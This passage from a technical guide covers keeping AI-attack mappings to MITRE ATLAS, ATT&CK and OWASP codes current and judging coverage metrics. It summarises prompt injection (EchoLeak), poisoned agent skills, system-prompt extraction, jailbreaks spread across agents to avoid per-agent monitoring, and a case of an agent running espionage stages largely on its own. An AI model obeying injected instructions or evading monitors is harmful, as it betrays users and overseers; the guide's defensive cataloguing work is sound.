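A stronger candidate for a new entry is spreading jailbreak attempts over dozens of agents so that no single agent's monitoring raises an alarm. Each attempt fits AML.T0054, but that identifier doesn't record how the attacker avoids detection. Before proposing an entry, someone would need to check whether existing evasion techniques already cover the method and show that it works. A model's description of a plausible threat doesn't meet even the Feasible standard. Nguyen and colleagues were still surveying the evidence for individual threats when they published their scores.

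Their percentages are therefore more useful for choosing where to look than for counting missing techniques. Before basing a proposal on a low score, a mapper has to run the same checks on the item as for a single attack.

### Early entries and late entries

ATT&CK's rule keeps out attacks that nobody uses, but it also means the first real incidents happen before a code exists. MITRE updates ATT&CK only about every six months, which can add to the delay. ATLAS accepts earlier evidence and now releases updates monthly, but it can still be late. AML.T0085, Data from AI Services, came too late for the first mappings of EchoLeak, so anyone who counts attacks by that code will miss EchoLeak unless someone has since added the code to its mapping.

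Adding entries early also has drawbacks. Each new entry is another definition for mappers to consider and another item that a test suite must address to claim full coverage. If MITRE bases a definition on a single demonstration, later attacks may fit it poorly. A coverage percentage also counts a method demonstrated only in a laboratory the same as one that attackers use every week.

The poisoned skill is a good argument for adding entries early. The researchers demonstrated it in January 2026, and MITRE published the case two weeks later. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied OpenClaw's marketplace from February to May. It found that a server from earlier malicious campaigns was still receiving new skills more than three months after its public disclosure. If MITRE had waited for a long record of real attacks, analysts would have had to describe these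 campaigns without the case or the new code.

Maturity labels let MITRE publish an entry early without suggesting that attackers already use the technique. MITRE can raise the label as evidence arrives, while the identifier stays the same. In its February report on OpenClaw, for example, MITRE labelled all three forms of prompt injection Demonstrated. By July, the data file listed the direct form as Realized.

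An ATLAS maturity label shows the strongest kind of evidence for a technique, not how common the technique is, so one real incident can be enough for Realized. The label also depends on people reporting what they find, and a technique may stay at Demonstrated because victims didn't report attacks. A team that finds such a technique in its own incident logs may therefore help other mappers more by reporting the incident to MITRE than by proposing a new identifier.

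## Keeping cross-references current

A mapping can become wrong without anyone editing it, because MITRE and OWASP keep revising their entries. OWASP may give an identifier a new meaning, and MITRE may split an entry in two, widen its definition or remove it. Software that only checks whether an identifier exists will miss most of these changes.

### Reused codes

The codes in OWASP's language model list are based on rank, so a new ranking changes which risks the codes refer to. SC Media lists the 2026 order. Invicti gives the earlier position of most entries, and *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, on an independent reference site, has the 2025 codes for several others.

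| Code | 2025 meaning | 2026 meaning | Where the 2025 category is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | LLM01 |
| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 |
| LLM03 | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency | LLM04 |
| LLM04 | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain | LLM05 |
| LLM05 | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning | LLM10 |
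| LLM06 | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption | LLM03 |
| LLM07 | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation | LLM08, as Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM08 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure | LLM09 |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM07 |
| LLM10 | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling | LLM06 |

Eight of the ten codes have a new meaning, and all eight still look valid.

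Converting old records one code at a time can also corrupt them. Suppose a script works down the list, changing every LLM03 to LLM04, then every LLM04 to LLM05, including those it has just changed. A supply chain finding passes through LLM04, LLM05 and LLM10 and ends up as LLM06, Unbounded Consumption. Five of the eight categories end up with the wrong code. The script has also merged them with other categories, so nobody can undo the damage without a backup. Writing the year in every code prevents this, because "LLM03:2025" can't be confused with "LLM03:2026".

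Including the year also keeps links to other documents accurate. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* links LLM04:2025, Data and Model Poisoning, to the data section of a maturity model for agent security. Without the year, the same link would connect supply chain risks to that section.

One category, System Prompt Leakage, changed scope as well as number when it became the broader Hidden Context Exposure. Findings already mapped to it still fit, so software can move them to the new identifier. But a person has to look for findings that were left out of the old category and belong in the new one. For example, a mapper who found leaked tool definitions in 2025 may have rejected the category because no system prompt had leaked.

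### A tactic that split

In ATT&CK v19, released on 28 April 2026, MITRE split the Enterprise tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. According to SCYTHE, a company that sells attack simulation software, Stealth kept the old code, TA0005, and Defense Impairment got a new one, TA0112. SCYTHE describes Stealth as hiding from defenders and Defense Impairment as breaking their ability to detect anything.

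For example, TA0005 was the right code in v18.1 for an attacker who switches off a logging service, but in v19 it means that the attacker hid.

The July 2026 ATLAS file still links ATLAS's own Defense Evasion tactic, AML.TA0007, to TA0005. The link works but now leads to only part of the old tactic. MITRE defines AML.TA0007 in terms of avoiding detection, which is closest to Stealth. But AML.T0107, Exploitation for Defense Evasion, includes exploiting flaws to disable security software, which is closer to Defense Impairment, so no single replacement code is right for every record.

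The ATT&CK v19 tactic that replaces a Defense Evasion label depends on what the attacker did. In the EchoLeak record, that label covers Copilot leaving the attacker's email out of its answer. This hid the source of the attack without disabling anything, so a mapper would choose Stealth.

SCYTHE says that every detection rule, report and coverage map that mentions Defense Evasion now has to point to one of the two new tactics. That is good advice for rules and maps in daily use, but it goes too far for finished reports. In those, a label that reads "TA0005, Defense Evasion, ATT&CK v18.1" is still correct, and only a bare "TA0005" needs fixing.

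### Definitions that grew or narrowed

In autumn 2025, MITRE renamed AML.T0053 from LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. The new name is broader because it includes tools that few people would call plugins, such as a built-in ability to run code, and attacks that invoke a tool without compromising it. The entry, last modified on 31 July 2026, also covers an agent that opens an installed app through a link, even if the app isn't one of the agent's tools.

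Existing AML.T0053 labels probably still fit the broader definition. The attacks to recheck are those that a mapper considered for this label in 2024 but rejected because no plugin was involved. A column of rejected alternatives also helps here, because it makes those attacks easy to find. When a definition becomes narrower, the existing labels need rechecking instead.

AML.T0110, AI Agent Tool Poisoning, may need the second kind of check. MITRE modified it on the same day, and the current text excludes harmful data that an uncompromised tool retrieves. That data belongs under AML.T0099. Anyone who mapped a poisoned document to AML.T0110 in the spring should read the new text.

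MITRE also gave AML.T0110 three sub-techniques that day, for poisoning a tool's description, its program code and the responses it returns. Older AML.T0110 labels remain correct but are less precise than they could be. MITRE labels the maturity of the parent and the program code form as Realized, the description form as Demonstrated, and the response form as only Feasible. A team that copied "Realized" from the parent would overstate the evidence for poisoned responses.

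### Merged and missing entries

Neither AML.T0058 nor AML.T0104 is in the July 2026 file. MITRE probably merged both into AML.T0115, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, which has a created date of 31 July.

There is a strong case for matching AML.T0058 to AML.T0115.001, Models. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models*, a page in the D3FEND catalogue of defences, still listed AML.T0058 in August 2026. It defines the technique as publishing a poisoned model, either new or adapted from an existing one, in a model registry or code repository, from which it may reach a victim through the supply chain. The definition of AML.T0115.001 includes all of these elements.

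Identifying AML.T0104 takes more inference. Vectra AI lists "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" as an addition in the February 2026 release but doesn't give its code. The techniques on either side, AML.T0103 and AML.T0105, were created on 28 and 30 January, which fits that release. No technique from AML.T0103 upwards has that name now, but AML.T0115.002, AI Agent Tools, covers the same act. A mapper can reasonably treat it as the successor to AML.T0104 if they record that this is a judgement.

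The remaining sub-technique, AML.T0115.000, covers poisoned datasets and may also have replaced an older entry. The copy of ATLAS in MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat information, refers to an entry on publishing poisoned data. Teams should check the codes on old dataset cases too.

A team could have moved its record of the poisoned skill for the OpenClaw agent to the new code in February and then had to move it again in July. The current entry for AML.T0115.002 mentions OpenClaw's registry as a place where attackers share poisoned tools.

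ATT&CK makes withdrawals easier to follow. In its release notes, MITRE calls an entry revoked if another entry replaces it, deprecated if it is out of use without a replacement, and deleted if it is no longer in the data. In v19, MITRE revoked nine techniques for industrial control systems and named a replacement for each, so software can follow the link. For example, Default Credentials became a sub-technique called Insecure Credentials: Default Credentials. In the July ATLAS file, AML.T0058 looks deleted, although another entry probably replaced it.

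Withdrawn entries can also return. In v20, dated 13 October 2026, MITRE restored the mobile technique Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, last seen in v11. MITRE replaced v11 in October 2022, so the technique was out of use for almost four years. A team should therefore keep withdrawn codes in its database, record their status, and never reuse their numbers for local entries.

### Faults in the July 2026 ATLAS file

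Some cross-references are wrong from the start. The corrections below are inferences from the rest of the file and from ATT&CK.

| Entry | Fault | Likely correction |
|---|---|---|
| AML.M0020, Generative AI Guardrails | Links "AI Telemetry Logging" to AML.M0021, which is Generative AI Guidelines | AML.M0024 |
| AML.T0091.001, Web Session Cookie | Links "Steal Web Session Cookie" to AML.T0103, which is Deploy AI Agent | AML.T0113 |
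| AML.T0091.001 | Has Predictive AI as its only platform, though the text concerns chat histories and agent control panels | Add Generative AI and Agentic AI |
| AML.T0106, Exploitation for Credential Access | Has the same ATT&CK reference as AML.T0107, T1211 | T1212 |
| AML.M0022, Generative AI Model Alignment | Has a modified date of 31 July 2025 but cites papers from May and June 2026 | 31 July 2026 |
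| AML.T0052.001, Deepfake-Assisted Phishing | Has the label Feasible, though the text describes real frauds | Realized |

A script can find the two bad links by comparing each link's text with the name of the entry it leads to. It would also flag some harmless differences, such as link text that includes the parent technique's name, but a person could dismiss those quickly. The wrong ATT&CK reference is harder to find because the ATLAS file gives only a code and a web address for it. T1211 is a real code, so the script would also need the ATT&CK data to catch the error.

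Because of the platform fault, a team that filtered the file for Agentic AI would miss AML.T0091.001, even though an attacker could use a stolen cookie to take control of an agent.

The deepfake label is the most debatable because the call targets a person, not an AI system. But MITRE labels ordinary phishing (AML.T0052) and impersonation (AML.T0073) as Realized, and these also target people, so the deepfake label seems more likely to be an oversight.

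Release 2026.08 may have corrected some of these faults, so anyone who finds one should check the newest file before reporting it to MITRE. Until MITRE fixes a fault, a team should record the correction as a local note, because editing its copy of the file without comment would leave it with an "ATLAS 2026.07" that differs from everyone else's.

### A stale claim about what ATLAS lacks

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says in a March 2026 draft that ATLAS lacks command and control and lateral movement. MITRE dates the Command and Control tactic to April 2024 and Lateral Movement to October 2025, so the draft was nearly two years out of date on the first and about five months on the second.

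The simplest explanation is that someone worked from an old copy or summary. Claims that something is missing go out of date especially easily, because a single new entry makes them false. Naming the release prevents this. "ATLAS v5.0.0 has no Lateral Movement tactic" was true in September 2025 and will stay true whatever later releases add. The version number also shows readers that the claim may not apply to the current release.

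### What to store with each code

A version pin has to identify the version of the catalogue's data, as in "ATLAS data 5.0.0". In September 2025, MITRE released version 4.6.0 of the ATLAS website together with version 5.0.0 of the data, so "ATLAS 4.6" could refer to that website or to an older data release.

Teams that use Git can tie their tools to an exact version of the ATLAS data by adding it as a submodule, which is a link to one specific state of another project. Their software will then read the same file until someone chooses to update it. The ATLAS website includes the data this way, according to documentation copied by Ecosyste.ms.

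The technique's name belongs next to its code because it helps people notice when the code has changed meaning. The UUID is useful too, but only with a note of its source. A file history hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows that MISP changed its UUID for AML.T0001 from one beginning 4f8b3c84 to one beginning 8f510e67. MITRE's July file uses a third, beginning 4f36677b. A program that matched MISP's records to MITRE's by UUID would treat the two records as different techniques.

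The name of AML.T0001 has also changed, but its code has not. The name is "Search for Publicly Available Adversarial Vulnerability Analysis" in a 2024 copy at CIRCL and "Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis" in the July file.

A UUID may not reveal a reused code either. The format of the UUIDs in the July file indicates that software computed them from text rather than generating them at random. If that text is the code itself, a new technique assigned an old code would also get the old UUID, and only a saved copy of the old definition would show that the code had been reused.

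A complete entry for one mapping might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Code and name | AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Tactic | AML.TA0005, Execution |
| Release | ATLAS data 2026.07 |
| UUID and source | b23b5475-a05e-5b4a-8e9f-8c758dd0cda8, from MITRE's ATLAS file |
| Definition | Saved copy of the data file |
| Last review | Date and reviewer |

A crosswalk needs to specify a version of each catalogue it connects, because a change to either one can break a row. OWASP (2026) says its new language model guide maps the risks to ATLAS, CWE, the NIST framework and the agentic list. OWASP dates the guide to 3 August, three days after the creation date of AML.T0115. Before copying a mapping from the guide, a mapper should find out which ATLAS release the guide refers to.

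### Comparing two releases

Modified dates in ATLAS are not a reliable way to find entries that need review. A search for recent dates would return many entries whose meaning hadn't changed, because of the apparent bulk edit of 27 May 2026. It would also miss AML.M0022, whose modified date is a year too early.

Comparing the content is more reliable and takes a fairly short script:

1. Load both files and give their fields the same names, since MITRE changed some field names in format 6.
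2. List the codes that are in only one of the files.
3. For every other code, compare the name, definition, tactics, parent, platforms, maturity label and ATT&CK reference. Ignore dates and line breaks.
4. For each missing code, search the new definitions for similar wording.
5. List the team's mappings that use each changed or missing entry.

A team would use the fourth step to find the probable successor to AML.T0058. A search for "poisoned model" leads to AML.T0115.001, and a person can then compare the two definitions.

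### ATT&CK's changelogs and ATT&CK Sync

Teams that use ATT&CK can skip most of that work because MITRE publishes the comparison. Its detailed changelog shows the old and new values of each changed field. One changelog includes a modified date that moved from 24 October to 6 November 2025, the removal of three contributors' names and a revised description. Of these, only the description could affect a mapping. MITRE also publishes the changelog as a JSON file, so a script can discard the dates and names and pass on the rest.

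Each changelog covers only the changes from one release to the next. For v20, MITRE links one file for the changes from 19.2 to 20.0 and another for 20.0 to 20.1. A team still using 18.1 has to read every changelog since that release. If it read only the newest one, it would miss the split of Defense Evasion.

Every ATT&CK entry also has its own version number. A major change raises it from 1.0 to 2.0, for example, and a minor change from 1.0 to 1.1, while a patch, such as a typo fix, leaves it the same. In the release notes, MITRE defines major and minor changes only by the change in number, not by how much the meaning changed. A team can safely let software handle patches, but someone should read the new text even after a minor change.

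Technique totals can't replace a changelog, because additions and deprecations can offset each other. MITRE added some techniques for industrial control systems and deprecated others between v19 and v20, but the total only fell from 79 to 78.

ATT&CK Sync is a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense that MITRE says is meant to help organisations bring new ATT&CK versions into their internal systems and processes. The ATLAS team has its own copy of the code on GitHub, which suggests an interest in doing the same for ATLAS but doesn't show that ATLAS has equivalent changelogs. Tools like this can show a team which entries changed, but judging whether an attacker's action still fits the new definition takes evidence that only the team has.

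### Automatic and manual changes

| Change | Example | What software can do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date, typo or contributor | A new modified date | Update the pin | Nothing |
| New name, same meaning | AML.T0001 | Update the name and keep the old one | Nothing |
| New number, same category | LLM06:2025 to LLM03:2026 | Convert all codes in one pass | Check a sample |
| Revoked, with one replacement | Default Credentials in ATT&CK | Apply the replacement | Check a sample |
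| Split | TA0005 | List the affected mappings | Choose from the evidence |
| Wider definition | AML.T0053 | List attacks where a mapper rejected the code | Reconsider them |
| Narrower definition | Possibly AML.T0110 | List attacks that have the code | Check each one |
| Missing, with no stated replacement | AML.T0058 | Search for similar definitions | Confirm the successor |
| New entry | AML.T0110.001 | List mappings to the closest older entries | Decide whether the evidence supports the new code |

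As with a model's suggestions, a reviewer should read the evidence and the new definition before looking at the old label.

Detection rules, coverage claims and collections that people search need current codes, but a closed incident report that is properly pinned to a framework version can stay as it is. If someone updates an old record, the original label should remain beside the new one so that past reports can still be checked against their data.

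Comparisons over time are an exception. A chart of attacks from 2024 to 2026 needs to use the same catalogue release for all three years. Otherwise, a change in the catalogue can look like a change in what attackers do.

### A review budget for 500 mappings

Suppose a team wants to move 500 mappings, each assigning one code to one attack, to a new release. All the inputs below are assumptions chosen to show the calculation.

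| Work | Mappings in the group | Mappings a person reviews | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry unchanged | 300 | 15 | 6 | 1.5 |
| New name, new number or one clear replacement | 125 | 25 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Definition changed | 60 | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| Entry split or missing | 15 | 15 | 25 | 6.25 |
| Second person maps some of the last two groups without seeing the labels | 75 | 15 | 15 | 3.75 |
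| Running the comparison and writing the change log | | | | 4 |
| Total | | | | 28.75 |

Reviewing all 500 by hand at 12 minutes each would take 100 hours, so sorting the changes first saves about 70% of the work.

The total depends mostly on how many definitions changed. If 120 had changed instead of 60, with 240 entries unchanged and the same sampling rates, the total would rise to about 43 hours. A team can replace this assumption with a real count by running the comparison before it sets the budget. Timing 20 reviews would give it a better estimate of the minutes each review takes.

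Grouping the mappings by entry saves time. Suppose the 60 mappings with changed definitions use only ten techniques. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes studying each technique's changed definition and then five minutes on each mapping, the work takes 7.5 hours instead of 12.

The small sample in the top row is a weak check. Even if all 15 mappings are correct, the error rate among the 300 could still be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level, because 0.82^15 is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 5% would mean checking about 59 mappings, which would take nearly six hours. This may be worthwhile the first time a team uses its script, when a bug could affect every record.

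MITRE now releases ATLAS updates monthly, and few teams will want to spend 29 hours on each one. Teams can run the comparison every month, deal with missing and reused codes immediately, and leave changed definitions for a quarterly review. An entry that MITRE edits twice in a quarter then needs only one review.

### Publishing a change log

A team that shares its mappings should also publish what it changed and why. Three of the cases above would produce these entries:

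| Old label | New label | Reason | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM06:2025, Excessive Agency | LLM03:2026, Excessive Agency | OWASP changed the order | Software |
| AML.T0058, Publish Poisoned Models | AML.T0115.001, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (2026.07) | Old code missing; definitions match; successor inferred | Reviewer |
| TA0005, Defense Evasion (ATT&CK v18.1) | TA0112, Defense Impairment (v19) | MITRE split the tactic; the attacker disabled logging | Reviewer |

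The log should also record whether a label changed because the catalogue changed or because the team corrected a mistake. If a reviewer removes AML.T0054 from an attack because it never fit, earlier reports that used the label were wrong, and their readers may need to know. No such correction is needed if MITRE replaces AML.T0058 with AML.T0115.001, since the old label was right when the reports used it. Without the log, a customer who sees one code replaced by another can't tell why.

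## What shared identifiers are worth and what they cost

Making a mapping and keeping it current can take a team weeks of work a year. Shared identifiers should help people compare incidents, describe attacks in terms others know, and find gaps in their tests, but the evidence for these benefits is uneven. Thoughtworks, for example, bases its warning about teams without a shared vocabulary on its own experience and gives no measurements.

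### What 832 banned accounts asked Claude to do

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used ATT&CK codes to compare attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised each account's activity, identified the attacker's methods and matched them to ATT&CK v18. ATT&CK fits better than ATLAS here because these attackers were using an AI model against other targets, not attacking the model.

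The result was 13,873 observed actions under 482 codes. Guru and colleagues call these codes "techniques" in one place and "sub-techniques" in another. According to Security Boulevard's *What Does MITRE ATT&CK Coverage Really Mean?* (2026), ATT&CK has over 200 techniques and more than 400 sub-techniques, so the 482 codes probably include both. The 13,873 actions average 16.7 per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques per account. An "action" is therefore probably one technique counted once per account, however often the attacker asked for help with it.

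| Technique or tactic | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| T1587, Develop Capabilities (mostly writing malware) | 69% |
| T1027, Obfuscated Files or Information | 64.7% |
| T1005, Data from Local System | 55.9% |
| T1562, Impair Defenses | 54.9% |
| Lateral Movement (tactic) | 6.5% |

Most accounts wanted help building tools and hiding them. Only 54 wanted help moving through a victim's network, but their average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

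Anthropic designed the risk score, which gives up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and evasion, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for the impact. Guru and colleagues add these parts instead of multiplying them, so that an attacker with working malware and no known victim still gets a high score. The score measures how concerning a case is, not how likely the attack is to succeed. Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight, so the scoring method may partly explain its link with high scores.

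The more useful finding for mappers is that the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score, at 0.27, accounting for about 7% of the variation. The attacker with the maximum score, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. GTG-1002 stood out because it had connected Anthropic's coding agent to hacking tools and let the agent carry out several stages of an espionage campaign largely by itself.

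Guru and colleagues also compared the two halves of the year. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56%. Requests for help finding accounts on a system (T1087) rose by 8.9%, while those for help developing capabilities fell by 12%. They used the same ATT&CK release for both halves, so a change in the catalogue can't explain the shift. They acknowledge that better detection by Anthropic might explain part of it.

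The sample may not represent attackers in general, because Anthropic included only accounts that it had caught and that had left enough detail to map. Accounts with more detail probably show more techniques, so the median of 16 may be too high for banned accounts as a whole. The codes also record what people used Claude for, which may never have led to a successful attack.

Guru and colleagues report no check on the accuracy of the labels. Checking all 13,873 at five minutes each would take more than 1,150 hours. Checking a random sample of 400 would add only about 33 hours to a year's work and would estimate the accuracy to within about five percentage points.

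### Combining two sets of data

Shared codes also let one organisation use another's data. Anthropic supplied an analysis of 11 months of its own data for Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. For each technique that attackers had wanted AI to build into their tools, Verizon then counted the known examples of malware that already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the malware observations involved a technique with one known example or none.

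According to CGTN (2026), Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect. This is good evidence for the value of shared identifiers, because without them someone would have had to read thousands of descriptions and decide which malware each one resembled.

But the conclusion partly depends on how broad the codes are. For example, T1027 covers both simple encoding and malware that keeps changing its own form. If an attacker used AI to invent a new way of hiding code, a mapper would still label it T1027, so the new method would appear to have plenty of known examples. The comparison shows that attackers rarely asked for help with uncommon techniques, but it can't show that their methods within common techniques were familiar.

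According to CGTN, Verizon warned that fast progress in AI might already have made the finding obsolete, and the data don't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that Anthropic announced in April 2026.

### Describing attacks on a decoy

Elzer and colleagues used ATLAS to organise the requests strangers sent to their decoy, which imitated Ollama. They ran four copies, two on a cloud service and two on a university network, and recorded requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the requests only asked for information about the service or its models. The rest included attempts to read password files, mine cryptocurrency, run up computing costs and make the model reveal its instructions.

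Elzer and colleagues matched these behaviours to 14 of the 16 ATLAS tactics. The decoy's design largely ruled out the other two, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. Going through the full list of tactics was useful because it made the researchers state what their decoy couldn't have detected. A reader who saw only a list of observed attacks might have assumed attackers had no interest in those two tactics.

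The figure of 14 tactics is less informative than it seems. Elzer and colleagues don't count the requests under each tactic, so a handful of attempts to install mining software counts as much as thousands of scans. They also list one behaviour, reading files through manipulated paths, under Execution, Discovery and Collection. Under Exfiltration, they list test requests that could have sent data out, though the decoy held no real data.

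Elzer and colleagues assign no technique codes, which would have made their results easier to compare with other data. A company could then have checked whether its own logs contained the same mix of techniques. Typed instructions to ignore earlier instructions fit AML.T0051.000, direct prompt injection. Requests for the system prompt fit AML.T0056 or AML.T0069.002, depending on the attacker's purpose. Elzer and colleagues have published their data, so someone else could still add the codes.

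### Finding gaps in tests

Researchers often use different names for the same attack on language models. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) found 29 names for a single method, GCG, across 376 papers. GCG is an automated search for text that gets a model to comply with a harmful request. Counting names would therefore make the number of distinct attacks look much larger than it is.

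Iyer and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract attacks from 932 papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026. They merged duplicates, which reduced 6,366 mentions to 2,521 groups, and sorted the groups into a taxonomy with 507 end points, or leaves. Only 401 of the leaves contain an attack from the papers. They added the other 106 from the wider security literature and their own reasoning about threats.

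They then placed every leaf in a matrix. The rows are the attacker's targets, and the columns are the defences that the attack gets past:

- **Instructional**: the model's ranking of some instructions above others.
- **Persuasion**: its safety training.
- **Obfuscation**: filters on the input.
- **Cross-modal**: protections that work only on text, which an image or recording can avoid.
- **Indirect injection**: the boundary between trusted instructions and outside data.
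- **Model internals**: the model's architecture and internal workings.

The numbers below are leaves, and the words in brackets show which cells the three main benchmarks test. HarmBench covers the first row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the two tested cells under indirect injection.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
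| Safety and alignment bypass | 78 (partly) | 108 (tested) | 125 (tested) | 53 (partly) | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (tested) | 0 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (tested) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo together cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%. Three more benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, add no new cells. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and HarmBench shares none with either, although Iyer and colleagues say that none of the three overlap.

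The empty bottom row is the most practical result. Iyer and colleagues cite an attack that makes a model use up to 46 times as many tokens (the units of text it processes) while still answering correctly. All six benchmarks score the content of the answer, so none would detect that attack. Adding more prompts wouldn't help, because a tester would have to measure tokens, time and cost.

The gap under model internals matters less to teams that use a hosted model, because many attacks in that category require access to the model's internal workings, which those teams don't have. A company that runs an open model on its own servers has more reason to test for these attacks.

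The cell for stealing information through indirect injection has no leaves, although two benchmarks test this attack and EchoLeak used it. Iyer and colleagues attribute the gap to the papers in their collection. Their sorting may be another cause, since they placed 45 of the 49 indirect injection leaves under hijacking. An empty cell can therefore mean that the attacks are in the cell next to it. Two experts working separately chose the same cell for 86% of a sample, so the boundaries between cells are fairly clear but not sharp.

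### Why coverage percentages mislead

Coverage of the same matrix differs greatly depending on whether we count cells or leaves. The six tested cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves, or 81%. Leaving out the two partly tested cells lowers coverage to 17% of cells and 55% of leaves. Even these leaf figures overstate coverage, because they include every leaf in a tested cell. HarmBench's four cells contain 72% of all leaves, but it uses only 18 attack methods, so it can test at most 18 leaves individually, under 4% of the total.

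Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, because a type of attack has few leaves when few people have studied it. That is a fair objection to the 81%. But counting cells treats all 24 as equally important, including five with no leaves, and no evidence from real attacks supports that either.

Vendors' claims have the same weakness. Security Boulevard recommends asking a vendor that claims 100% ATT&CK coverage, "100% of what, exactly?" The vendor could mean techniques, sub-techniques, or only the techniques that its product's sensors can observe.

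A coverage percentage also doesn't measure how thoroughly a suite tests each technique. Suppose a catalogue has 100 techniques. Suite A runs one test for each of 40 techniques and scores 40%. Suite B tests the ten most common techniques thoroughly and scores 10%. To judge which suite does more good, a buyer needs to know how often attackers use each technique and how well the defences work after the team fixes what the tests found.

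The table below assumes that each attack uses one technique, that the ten common techniques account for 70% of attacks, and that the other 90 share the remaining 30% equally. Suite A includes five of the common techniques. The percentages for defences are also assumptions.

| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the catalogue | 40% | 10% |
| Share of attacks that use a tested technique | 47% | 70% |
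| Share of those attacks that the improved defences stop | 30% | 80% |
| Share of all attacks stopped | 14% | 56% |

Suite B does four times as much good with a quarter of the coverage. Different assumptions could reverse the result, and the coverage figures alone don't show which assumptions are right. The calculation also doesn't count attacks that existing defences stop without any testing.

Real attacks use several techniques, and blocking one of them may be enough. In EchoLeak, preventing the image from loading would have kept the data inside the company even after the prompt injection worked. If defences independently stopped each of three necessary steps half the time, they would stop 1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88% of attacks. In practice these outcomes are rarely independent, because an attacker who can get past one filter may know how to get past the next.

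Products that claim to cover the same ATT&CK technique don't consistently detect the same real threats. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) found this in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, a study of software that watches individual computers for attacks. This matters to buyers because, as they note, organisations increasingly judge their security by technique coverage and vendors use ATT&CK in their marketing.

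MITRE's own product evaluations avoid part of this problem by counting the steps of a simulated attack instead of catalogue entries. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) describes the measures. Telemetry coverage counts the steps a product recorded, analytic coverage counts the steps it reported as malicious, and visibility counts the steps it recorded or reported. If a product records 50 of 100 steps without reporting them and reports another 30 as malicious, its visibility is 80%, but an analyst who relies on warnings would learn of only 30 steps. The results may not hold for a different attack.

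### Weighting by frequency and severity

A better coverage figure gives more weight to techniques that are common or harmful. For each technique, a team can multiply the number of attacks by the average loss, then divide the total for the tested techniques by the total for all techniques.

| Technique | Attacks per year | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | $1,000 | $60,000 |
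| Y | 5 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Z | 35 | $2,000 | $70,000 |

A suite that tests only X covers 33% of these techniques, 60% of attacks and 16% of losses. All three figures are correct, but only the last shows that the suite leaves out the team's most expensive problem.

Good numbers for either weight are hard to get. Anthropic's data measure how often attackers wanted AI help with a technique, not how often they used it on a victim. Malware development would get the most weight based on those data, but it happens on the attacker's computer, where a defender can't see it. Lateral Movement would get very little weight, at 0.7% of observations, though Anthropic associates it with the highest risk.

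A single busy scanner can also distort counts from a decoy. One address sent 63,690 requests to one copy of the Ollama decoy, or 22% of everything Elzer and colleagues recorded. Counting addresses instead of requests would reduce this distortion, although an attacker can use many addresses.

Few victims publish their losses, so severity usually has to be estimated indirectly. *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (2022) treats a technique as more severe if it tends to occur alongside more tactics, based on the attackers listed in ATT&CK. This is practical, but it depends on which attackers have been documented, and a technique that ends an attack quickly could occur with few tactics and be just as harmful. In that study, weighting by risk produced the same top eight security controls as counting the techniques each control addressed, so a team that only needs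 to choose a few broad controls may not need weights.

Attackers also respond to defences. If Suite B's owner blocked the ten common techniques, some attackers would turn to the other 90, and last year's frequencies would no longer apply. A team using weights should update them regularly and keep a few tests for rare techniques.

### Effects on detection and response

Studies by Guru, Elzer, Iyer and their colleagues show that codes help researchers sort and compare information. None of the studies measured whether organisations with good mappings catch more attacks, which would be a larger benefit.

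Anthropic's work comes closest to evidence of a practical effect. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic expanded its automated detection to look for techniques associated with high risk scores. They don't report how many more attackers the change caught, or whether a list of the same behaviours without ATT&CK codes would have worked as well.

A direct test wouldn't be difficult to design. Two groups of analysts could investigate the same simulated attacks, one using coded reports of earlier incidents and the other using plain descriptions of the same length. Researchers could then compare how long each group took and how many of the attacker's steps it missed. For test coverage, a team could record every gap it found using the codes, whether anyone fixed it, and whether the fix later stopped an attack.

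### Time and training

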